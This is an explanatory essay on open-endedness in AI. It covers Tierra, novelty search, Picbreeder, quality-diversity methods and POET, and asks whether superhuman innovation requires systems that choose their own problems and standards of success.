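# Open-endedness in AI and whether superhuman innovation requires systems that set their own goals

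## What open-endedness means and where the idea came from

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing things that are both new and worth having. Biological evolution has done this for billions of years, and human culture and technology do it too. Most computer programs instead receive a problem, solve it or fail, and stop. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. Researchers disagree about whether a system that pursues only the goals people give it can keep inventing, or whether it must at some point choose its own.

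An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. An artifact is anything the system produces that someone can examine, such as a wing, a proof, a way of playing Go, or a maze for training robots. The definition needs an observer, which can be a person or a model, because whether an artifact is new or learnable depends on who is examining it. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but learn nothing from any of them. A superintelligent alien who knew a vast amount about aerospace would understand every design but find none of them new. Of the three observers, only a human student of engineering would find the designs new and also learn from them. The 2024 paper also states the definition mathematically.

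### Objectives, search and agents

Much of AI works by search, which means trying candidates and using the results to decide what to try next. Usually the search aims to increase an objective, which is a measure that someone fixes in advance. In drug discovery, the candidates might be molecules, and the objective might be how strongly each one blocks an enzyme that a parasite needs.

An evolutionary algorithm searches with a population of candidate solutions. It scores them, discards the weak ones, copies the strong ones with small random changes, and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and then receives a number, called the reward, based on how well it did. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, improved this way by playing against itself, with winning as the objective.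 Foundation models, of which language models are the best known, learn from very broad data, and developers then adapt them to many uses.

An agent is a program that acts, observes what happened and acts again, in a game, on a computer or in a laboratory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses a textbook definition in which intelligent agents perceive their environments and act to maximize the probability of achieving their goals. This definition does not specify where the goals come from.

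Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call the usual approach in machine learning "directed search". A designer writes the desired outcome as a formula, and the machine optimizes it. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions that might produce complex things, along with many other things nobody asked for.

### Tierra

The idea of building such conditions comes from artificial life, a field that studies living systems by trying to make them, mostly in software. Its researchers first spoke of "open-ended evolution". In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) trace the phrase to 1990s work by Kristian Lindgren and by the biologist Thomas Ray, whose program Tierra became one of the founding systems.

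In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) was unhappy with the evolutionary simulations of his day because the programmer decided in advance which genes existed and which traits the simulator would reward. Ray wrote that the organisms were therefore "not free to invent their own fitness functions". (A fitness function is the objective of an evolutionary algorithm.) He wanted selection to arise from the organisms' interactions, which required them to copy themselves.

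Tierra was a simulated computer with room for 60,000 machine instructions, which Ray called the soup. He put one program of 80 instructions into it that did nothing except reproduce. The program located its beginning and end, subtracted to get its length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a separate program. Each program got a small slice of processor time in turn. When the soup was about 80 percent full, a routine named the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though errors moved a program up the deletion queue. Tierra had no routine for scoring programs. Roughly one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits throughout the soup also flipped at a slower background rate.

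The first surprise was a parasite. Tierran programs locate code by matching short patterns of ones and zeros. In the ancestor, the pattern marking the start of the copying routine differed by one bit from the pattern marking the program's end. If that bit, in instruction 42, flipped, the program misidentified the start of its copying routine as its own end and calculated its length as 45 instructions. It therefore copied only those 45 to its offspring, which had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But Tierra's memory protection only stopped programs from overwriting one another, and any program could run a neighbor's code. The short program searched for a copying routine, found one in a neighbor, and used it to reproduce, with barely half as much to copy as the ancestor.

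Parasites of this kind typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites came next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, its processor never returned to the parasite's own code and copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. The soup now held many close relatives, and programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, until cheats invaded those groups as well. Ray had designed only the ancestor and the rules of the soup, and each new way of living depended on the one before it.

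In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms over a run in which processor time did not favor any particular size. The organisms grew longer but no more complex. One run is thin evidence about Tierra as a whole, but the result matches the field's general experience. In 1992, the philosopher Mark Bedau had introduced statistics for measuring how open-ended an artificial world is, and at least one successor to Tierra, Alastair Channon's Geb, passed the hardest version of the test based on them. Yet Stanley, Lehman and Soros wrote in *Open-endedness* (2017) that anyone watching could see that all these worlds remained "a far cry from nature".

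Part of the difficulty was defining what was missing. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe a very simple model by Arend Hintze that keeps generating new entities, all different but statistically much the same. Endless novelty of this kind isn't enough, so researchers in the field also speak of interestingness, the judgment that a new artifact is worth keeping or pursuing. Packard and colleagues acknowledge that the term is vague and subjective, and they list finding a more exact replacement among the field's open problems.

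### From a grand challenge to a company

Stanley and colleagues wrote their 2017 essay to bring open-endedness to researchers outside what they called a tiny niche of the scientific world. They asked computer scientists to think of life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain and still hasn't stopped. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms settle on a solution or get stuck, usually within days. Even novelty search, Stanley and Lehman's method of rewarding candidates for being different instead of better, eventually runs out of new possibilities, since a maze, for example, has only so many places to go. In nature, by contrast, solutions create new problems, as trees made it possible to live as a giraffe. The essay proposed open-endedness as a grand challenge on the scale of AI itself, and possibly as a path to AI. It also noted that people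 "invent new tasks" as well as solving the problems in front of them.

By then the subject extended beyond biology. Packard and colleagues note that a process can show ongoing creative productivity without being biological, or even evolutionary in Darwin's sense, so they speak of open-endedness in general. Machine learning researchers had their own reason to be interested. Ecoffet and colleagues observed in 2020 that these researchers were automating more and more of their own work, such as the design of neural networks, and that this trend, taken to its end, would produce software that runs a research program. An objective for such software is hard to write. For many years the AI community could not tell how much deep neural networks would achieve, and a search that kept only the methods that scored well at the time might have discarded them.

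Foundation models then supplied some knowledge of what people find interesting, which the artificial-life worlds had lacked. The models pick this up from vast amounts of human writing. In December 2025, the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presented open-endedness as an alternative to the mainstream practice of training on fixed data and tasks. In open-ended training, the learner gets an endless supply of new challenges it can learn from.

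In May 2026, the London start-up Recursive Superintelligence announced that it had raised over $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Its founders include Richard Socher, former chief scientist at Salesforce, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on superintelligence. The company's announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, promises AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The founders want an AI that poses its own research questions, but Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, found them guarded about how they plan to build it.

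Open-endedness still has no agreed definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds no rigorous one in the literature, despite the 2024 attempt. Some definitions also prejudge the question about goals. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines open-endedness as continual invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end", which excludes any system with a fixed objective, whatever it produces. Hughes and colleagues consider only the artifacts and the observer, and they count AlphaGo as open-ended within its narrow domain even though it was trained only to win at Go. Under their definition, whether a fixed objective rules out endless novelty is an empirical question.

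### Three levels of self-direction

"Choosing its own goals" covers several different kinds of freedom, and a drug-discovery system can serve to tell them apart.

At level 1, the system chooses the method for solving a problem that someone else has set. King describes an example called Eve, a robot scientist for early-stage drug discovery. People set the goal of the search, and Eve repeatedly tested compounds, learned from the measurements, and used what it had learned to pick the next compounds.

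At level 2 the system chooses which problems to work on. Given a laboratory and no assigned disease, it might pass over malaria, which many groups already study, for a neglected infection that suits its compounds. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, came close to this outside medicine by giving a coding agent only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data, and having it write candidate questions and choose one. In five consecutive runs, all of which Fujimura reports, the agent produced 77 candidates across nine fields and each time carried its chosen question through to a finished paper, with no research advice from people. A year earlier, however, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) had found that a language-model agent left to generate its own goals kept repeating tasks and was sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

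Fujimura's agent was also sensitive to wording. During development, with the field set to computer science, it mostly studied things like caches and tools for coding agents. After a new version of the instructions dropped the field and suggested societal problems instead, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of drinking water. Other parts of the instructions had also changed, so this wasn't a controlled test, but it suggests that level 2 comes in degrees. A system that is allowed to pick any tropical infection has some choice of problem, but much less than one that is allowed to switch from medicine to astronomy.

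At level 3 the system chooses the standard for judging its results. Suppose the drug system began by judging compounds on potency. It might later rate a weaker compound higher because clinics can store it without refrigeration, or count an explanation of how an infection evades the immune system as a success even if no drug follows.

A system could choose every problem it works on and still be judged by a measure that people wrote. It might choose which diseases to study, for example, but be scored on years of healthy life gained per dollar. Fujimura's agent was roughly in that position. It was instructed to select by impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, although it gave the scores itself and nothing enforced them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, draws much the same distinction between initiative (who selects the problem) and judgment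 (who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported). Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction from people, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out all the smaller tasks alone. In mid-2026, Yang thought that current models could not do this and that humans still decided which part of the code an AI should improve.

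Nobody holds a goal in evolution, whereas the discussion so far assumes that either people or the system does. Molds evolved penicillin without anyone choosing the experiment, the disease or the measure of success. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that biological evolution produced human intelligence even though its only incentive is to survive and reproduce. The organisms it produces do have goals, and these can differ from what evolution selects for. For example, people want sex but use birth control. Anyone who asks whether an open-ended system needs its own goals therefore has to say whether they mean the process as a whole or the agents inside it.

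Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman hold that ambitious discoveries come more readily to a search without an objective. Jeff Clune wants systems that also invent their own problems, and in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* he treats this program and self-improving AI as the same thing. Hughes, Rocktäschel and their co-authors consider open-endedness a condition of superintelligence but give priority to human observers. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Cédric Colas build autotelic agents, which generate and pursue their own goals. David Silver and Richard Sutton maintain that maximizing a reward is enough to produce intelligence, which would leave people free to set the reward. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, look for the source of invention in populations rather than in individual minds.

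## The case for searching without an objective

Stanley and Lehman's case against objectives starts from a common failure, in which a search keeps the candidates that score closest to its goal even though reaching the goal requires moving away from it first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, but a search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject that move. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. Pushing inward is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes another result reachable, often without resembling it.

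Stanley and Lehman expect deception to get worse as goals get more ambitious. An engineer can often work out the intermediate steps of a modest task and reward each one, but nobody knows the steps of an ambitious task, so nobody can write an objective that rewards them. In their 2015 book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend the argument to education and science funding. A review of the book on GreaterWrong gives the example of someone setting out a thousand years ago to build a computer. That person would probably not have begun with vacuum tubes, which the first computers needed but engineers had developed for other uses, such as radio.

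If nobody can recognize the stepping stones in advance, one option is to keep whatever is new and build on it. Thomas Ray had hoped competition among Tierra's programs would produce novelty. Lehman and Stanley rewarded novelty directly, so they could try this method on ordinary engineering problems as well as in artificial worlds.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first described the method. Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. Before a run, the experimenter decides how to describe a candidate's behavior. For a robot in a maze, the description might be just the spot where it ends up. The search then repeats four steps:

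1. Run the candidate and record its behavior.
2. Find the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in the archive, a stored collection of behaviors that were unusual when they first appeared. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from those k neighbors.
3. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, with small random changes.
4. Add a candidate's behavior to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

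As a formula, the novelty ρ of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the behavior nearest to x, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The 2008 experiments used 15 neighbors and a population of 250. The archive threshold started at 3, fell by 5 percent whenever 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, and rose by 20 percent if more than four candidates got in over the same span.

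In a small invented maze, each robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (0, 9). One corridor runs straight north from the start and stops at a wall just short of the goal. The only open route runs east from the start, turns north at (12, 0), and comes back to the goal from the far side. Robots A, B and C have gone up the corridor, and D has gone east. The archive holds one earlier robot that never left the start, and k is 2.

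| Robot | Ends at | Distance to goal | Two nearest neighbors | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 8) | 1 | B at 1, C at 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 7) | 2 | A at 1, C at 2 | 1.5 |
| C | (0, 5) | 4 | B at 2, A at 3 | 2.5 |
| D | (12, 0) | 15 | archived robot at 12, C at 13 | 12.5 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal favors A and discards D. A's offspring can do little except stop at the same wall. Even if D left a descendant that turned the corner and reached (12, 5), that descendant would still be about 12.6 from the goal, farther than every robot in the corridor, so the search would remain stuck in the dead end.

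Novelty search favors D, and with a threshold of 3 only D enters the archive. Suppose D then leaves the population after producing two offspring. One also stops at (12, 0), which is 0 from the archived D and 5 from its sibling, so its novelty is 2.5. The other reaches (12, 5), which is 5 from both, so its novelty is 5. The search now favors the robot that turned the corner, and the same pressure pushes later robots farther along the route, although the calculation never uses the goal's position.

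### Mazes and a walking robot

In the real experiments, a small neural network steered the robot. Six sensors gave it the distance to walls, and four worked as a compass toward the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved these networks, starting with very simple ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the robots, which were closeness to the goal, novelty, and a random number. They ran NEAT 40 times with each score on each of two mazes, and each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

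On the easier maze, both closeness and novelty succeeded in every run, but novelty needed 18,274 trials on average and closeness 56,334. Random scores succeeded in 21 runs. In the harder maze, the robot had to travel well away from the goal before it could get there. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, random scoring in 4, and closeness in 3. (A later passage in the 2011 paper gives 4 for closeness.) As a control, the random runs show that novelty search did more than relax selection pressure, and that the objective was no better a guide than chance in the harder maze.

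NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so a lack of such protection does not explain why the objective-driven runs failed. In 2009, Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm without this protection. According to the 2011 paper, he found that novelty alone reached a solution fastest, while novelty combined with closeness found more exact solutions.

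Lehman and Stanley then tried a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. At first such robots fall over, and an objective that rewards distance can favor those that fall the farthest. In 50 runs of each method, robots produced by novelty search covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for those bred for distance. The best robot from novelty search reached 13.7 meters, and the best one bred for distance reached 6.8 meters. More than 40 percent of the distance-driven runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

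The walking result is somewhat harder to interpret than the maze result. Novelty search compared the robots' positions at every second of the walk, whereas the distance score used only the start and the end. Lehman and Stanley argue that building the extra information into the objective would have favored a particular style of walking. They may be right, but the extra information could account for part of novelty search's advantage, and this experiment had no random control.

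### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, is the other main source of evidence. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a community whose members bred pictures and then continued breeding from one another's. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time, picked one or more, and got a new generation of variants. A small neural network produced each picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its brightness or color. In his 2014 talk *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counted over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures. Some visitors arrived with a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no target.

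The best-known picture is a skull, which took 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. The people who picked the early pictures liked them for what they were and couldn't have known what they would lead to.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six Picbreeder pictures into objectives. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but a program now selected candidates by their resemblance to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15. The search reproduced the simplest picture in 14 runs, a crescent in 11, and an eye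 in 1. It never reproduced the other three (a warped pattern, a butterfly and the skull). The successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations, while the original eye had taken 12.

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the first seven or so pictures leading to the original eye look nothing like an eye. A better measure of resemblance would therefore have made matters worse, because the search would have been even more likely to discard those pictures.

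The experiment has a selection effect, however, because the experimenters chose the targets from among Picbreeder's successes, and Picbreeder had produced the skull only once. They did not test whether a second Picbreeder would produce it again, and they say that re-evolving it from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person. They answer that a search deserves credit for producing interesting things in general: "Once, after all, is enough for nature." The maze experiments suggest something different, that ignoring a goal can be a good way to reach it. Picbreeder suggests that people who don't insist on a particular result can get many good ones, which is more plausible but less useful to someone who needs a specific result.

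Removing the target is also not enough by itself, because what the search finds depends heavily on who or what does the choosing. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models had no assigned target, yet they often published dozens of near-copies of one picture and kept returning to the same favorites. The human collection scored 0.681 on a measure of visual diversity, while the models' collection scored 0.614. Giving the models a thousand different personalities raised their score to 0.665, but 10 to 20 percent of the pictures were then noisy patterns that a person could not recognize as anything.

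### Whether the route matters

More recently, Stanley has studied whether a network found without a target has a better internal structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues reproduced the skull almost perfectly using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts the connections step by step to reduce an error. This qualifies the 2011 failure, since it shows that a different search method could reach the skull with an objective. But the researchers gave gradient descent the finished picture to copy and a network layout derived from the evolved one. When they used the evolved layout unmodified, it failed.

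The two networks produce the same skull but are organized differently. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single connection can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Similar changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured", because it stores one regularity, such as left-right symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because it mixes features that should be separate. They suspect that large language models have the same defect and are less creative because of it, but their detailed comparison covers only three pictures.

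In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) found that Picbreeder's tidier networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained ones when retrained. They repeatedly retrained each network to change part of a picture and then change it back, and checked how well the rest of the picture survived. The benefit depended on the changes suiting the way the network was already organized.

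Open-ended search may not be necessary for this benefit, however. In *Are UFOs Real?*, which Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalized the first network during training for activity that compresses badly. With this addition, gradient descent produced a much more orderly version of a Picbreeder butterfly. On a modular arithmetic task, a small language-model-style network learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone, a standard remedy. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that well-chosen penalties may do what had seemed to require an open-ended search.

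This removes one of the stronger technical reasons for avoiding objectives. It is also a fair example of a stepping stone, since the idea for the penalty came from studying pictures that strangers had bred for fun.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not favor useful results. Once a robot has solved the maze, the search can go on forever finding robots that stop in slightly different places, and Lehman and Stanley concede that a person would find these underwhelming. Quality diversity methods address this by keeping the best solution found in each of many niches.

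The best-known of them is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Suppose a drug-discovery system uses it to sort compounds by molecular weight and solubility. The two properties form a grid, and each cell holds the most potent compound found so far with that combination. The system picks a compound from the grid, alters it slightly, and measures the new compound's potency and both properties to find its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a less potent compound, the system puts the new one there. Otherwise it discards the new one.

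A compound therefore competes only with others of its kind. A weak but unusual one can survive for a long time, and one of its descendants may be the best in a different cell. Kumar and colleagues call this "goal switching", and POET later applied it to training environments that the system creates.

Theoretical analysis of quality diversity algorithms came late. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023), which calculated how long a simple version of MAP-Elites takes on several standard problems, found only one earlier analysis of the kind. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proved that these methods can help even when the only aim is to find the best solution. Consistent with this, Earle and colleagues note that evolving toward the Picbreeder targets with a single objective fails, and that adding quality diversity helps.

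These results favor variety, but they don't count against objectives in general. MAP-Elites still needs a measure of quality, which in the example is potency. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) presents a method for solving deceptive problems with objectives and no explicit mechanism for keeping candidates diverse. The problem in the maze may have been ranking every robot by one number.

### Objections and concessions

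Novelty is also an objective by the usual definition, because people fix its formula in advance and the search tries to raise the score. Lehman and Stanley come close to granting this in the 2008 paper, which describes a search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". But the novelty score for any given behavior keeps changing. In the small maze, stopping at (12, 0) earned 12.5 the first time and 2.5 the second, so the search could not settle there. The maze results are evidence against fixed targets, but they leave open whether a search can do without any measure. Lehman and Stanley also still had to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop.

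People also choose how to describe behavior, and that choice can include knowledge of the problem. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position because the task was to reach a place. They then tested other descriptions on the hard maze. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but the search still worked. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, success fell to 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite parts of the maze could then look identical.

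So the description can be crude, but someone has to know which differences matter. That is easy in a maze and much harder for a scientific theory or a piece of music. Novelty search therefore gives the system very little self-direction. No one gives it a target, but people write the standard used to score its results, and the system cannot revise that standard.

The most damaging result for novelty search comes from a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed. Robots could wander off into empty space, where every new stopping point counted as novel. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and the objective-driven search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Lehman and Stanley accept that their method depends on surroundings that limit what a candidate can do. One remedy they suggest is a minimal requirement that every candidate must meet before its novelty counts,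 much as organisms can live in many ways but must reproduce. Many real problems constrain candidates far less than a walled maze does, so in practice the method's success depends heavily on choosing that requirement well.

In their 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general, and they recommend using objectives to refine a solution once a broader search has found one. According to the *Review Essay* on their book, they also accept that modest objectives work. The essay raises the moon landings as an obvious counterexample to their doubts about ambitious objectives, since people seem to have pursued that goal directly and reached it. One answer is that the main stepping stones were already in place when President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961. By then, a rocket had already carried a person into orbit.

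That answer makes the argument hard to refute. If a goal counts as modest whenever people reach it by aiming at it, then by definition no one can reach an ambitious goal that way. The 2011 paper has a similar flaw, because it calls a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time. To use the argument, a research director would need to know beforehand whether the stepping stones to a goal already exist, and neither the mazes nor Picbreeder provides a way to test this.

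Stanley now leads an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific research. The company's profile *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) presents open-ended search as core infrastructure for scientific superintelligence. It begins with Thomas Sheppard, first author of *Are UFOs Real?*, who once interned at a synthetic diamond company. That company threw out batches that looked substandard, but one was so strange that Sheppard kept analyzing it. No laboratory can follow up every odd batch, and a novelty score can't show which ones are worth studying because it measures only how odd they are.

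## The case that a system must invent its own problems

Novelty search and MAP-Elites explore a world that people built and that doesn't change during a run, so they eventually run out of new things to find. An opponent that keeps improving only delays this. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that practice at Go will never produce a program that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that a search meant to keep going must generate problems as well as solutions.

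Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, used an earlier and very simple method to do this. They evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of small neural networks that steer through mazes. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The method has no archive and no novelty score, yet a single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that evolution in a simulated world stagnated both when the requirement for reproduction was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely.

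Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in minimal criterion coevolution. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better. And if a mutation produces a slightly harder maze that no network can solve, the algorithm discards it at once, even if one of the networks could have learned to solve it with some training. Their own algorithm, POET, includes this training.

### How POET works

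The learner in POET is a simulated two-legged walker, and the problems are obstacle courses seen from the side. A neural network reads 24 measurements, including the distance to obstacles ahead, and drives the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its joints, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. A short list of numbers describes each course's ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground.

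A run starts with one flat course and one untrained network. From then on every course has its own network, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Each network practices on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network toward the copies that scored well.
2. At intervals, courses whose networks score at least 200 can have offspring. The program makes 512 altered courses, with stumps 0.2 units higher, say, or gaps 0.4 units narrower, and gives each one a copy of its parent's network.
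3. It discards a new course if the copied network scores below 50, which means the course is too hard for now, or above 300, which means it is too easy.
4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the novelty-search formula with five neighbors. The distances here are between the numbers that describe the courses.
5. Starting with the most novel course, it tries out all the existing networks, gives the course a copy of the best one, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. It admits the courses that pass, up to a quota. When the population exceeds 20 courses, the oldest ones retire to an archive.
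6. At intervals, it also tries every network on every other active course, both as it is and after one round of practice there. If a visitor beats the resident network, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The last step, called transfer, produced the most surprising behavior. *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019) follows it through one parent course and its child. On the flat starting course, the first network learned to shuffle along on bent knees. By iteration 400 it scored 298, well above the 200 needed for offspring, and the course produced a child with small stumps. A copy of the network scored 207 on the child course, within the limits, although the walker often stumbled.

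Over the next several hundred iterations, the network on the child course learned to stand up and jump over the stumps, scoring 304 at iteration 1,175. A copy then took over the flat course with a score of 311, and further practice raised this to 349 by iteration 2,300. When the researchers left the shuffling network on the flat course and turned transfer off, it never got past 309. The walker learned to cross flat ground well by first learning a harder course, an order most teachers would not choose.

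### Whether POET's detours were necessary

Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler training could match these results. They first trained new networks from scratch, with the same optimizer, on five courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a staircase with very large steps, and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps, all far below 230. The walkers had learned to go forward until they met a difficult obstacle and then stand still, because falling cost 100 points.

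The researchers next tried a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks ordered so that each is hard but learnable for the current learner. Training began on flat ground, and each time the network scored 200, the program moved the obstacles a little closer to those of the target course. The researchers graded each target course by how many of three conditions it met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6 units wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. Networks trained with the curriculum often solved courses that met one condition, but they fell short on those that met two or three.

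Finally, they ran POET three more times without transfer. Those runs solved no course that met all three conditions.

The last comparison is the cleanest because only one thing changed. The other two have the same selection effect as the Picbreeder experiment, since their targets were courses that POET had already solved. POET might do just as badly on a course that someone else picked, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching any particular one. The curriculum also received only the amount of training that POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors, not the amount used on the whole population. A better-designed curriculum might have done better. The experiments do show that an obvious training sequence can fail where a detour works, and that the detour is hard to guess.

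POET has some self-direction at level 2 because it selects which courses to work on, though all of them are obstacle courses built from the same few parts. It has none at level 3, because people wrote the reward, the limits of 50 and 300, and the novelty formula. Wang and colleagues believe a truly open-ended system would eventually have to vary the reward too, but they left that for future work.

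### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only rearrange a few kinds of obstacle, up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers that described each landscape with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Picbreeder used the same type of network to draw its pictures. Enhanced POET's networks start out simple, producing flat or sloping ground, and mutations add neurons and connections. In theory they can produce a landscape of any shape and level of detail.

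This change made the old novelty formula useless because it left no short list of numbers to compare. The new measure compares courses by how the walkers' networks rank on them. Every network in the population and the archive attempts each course. The program clips extreme scores, which show only that a course is far too hard or far too easy for that network, and then converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The difference between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

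Suppose three walkers, A, B and C, are compared on different courses, and C walks with one leg raised. On flat ground, A does best and C does worst because the raised leg wastes energy, so their ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gently rolling course that produces the same order is at a distance of 0 from the flat course, so it doesn't count as new, however different it looks. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps and the order reverses. The ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5), at a distance of about 1.41 from the flat course.

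The calculation doesn't refer to walking, so it could work for any kind of problem on which agents receive scores. But on the original obstacle courses, the new measure needed 82.4 percent more computation than the old one to produce the same range of courses. Wang and colleagues offset some of this increase by making transfer harder, requiring a visiting network to beat the best of the resident's last five scores. The share of transfer attempts that succeeded fell from about 50 percent to 22 percent, probably because many of the original transfers had been luck. POET still reached similar results, with about 80 percent of the computation.

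Enhanced POET introduced a measure of whether a run is still making progress. It counts the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every network the run has produced so far, and that the run eventually solves. This is close to the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues later proposed, with the population of networks as the observer. On this measure, the original POET leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still climbing at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because the harder courses took longer to learn. VentureBeat reports totals of 175 courses for Enhanced POET and roughly 85 for the original.

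Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier comparisons on 15 courses, taken from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. Direct training with either of two algorithms solved none of the late courses. A curriculum that gradually turned flat ground into the target course did well on early courses but much worse on late ones.

However, the progress measure records only whether courses are new and learnable for the walkers. A person might lose interest in similar jagged hillsides long before the count levels off. The walkers also became specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested the networks from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, no network could handle most of them, and many failed on courses created before their own. As the problems grew more varied, the system produced more kinds of narrow skill, which is still some way from general intelligence.

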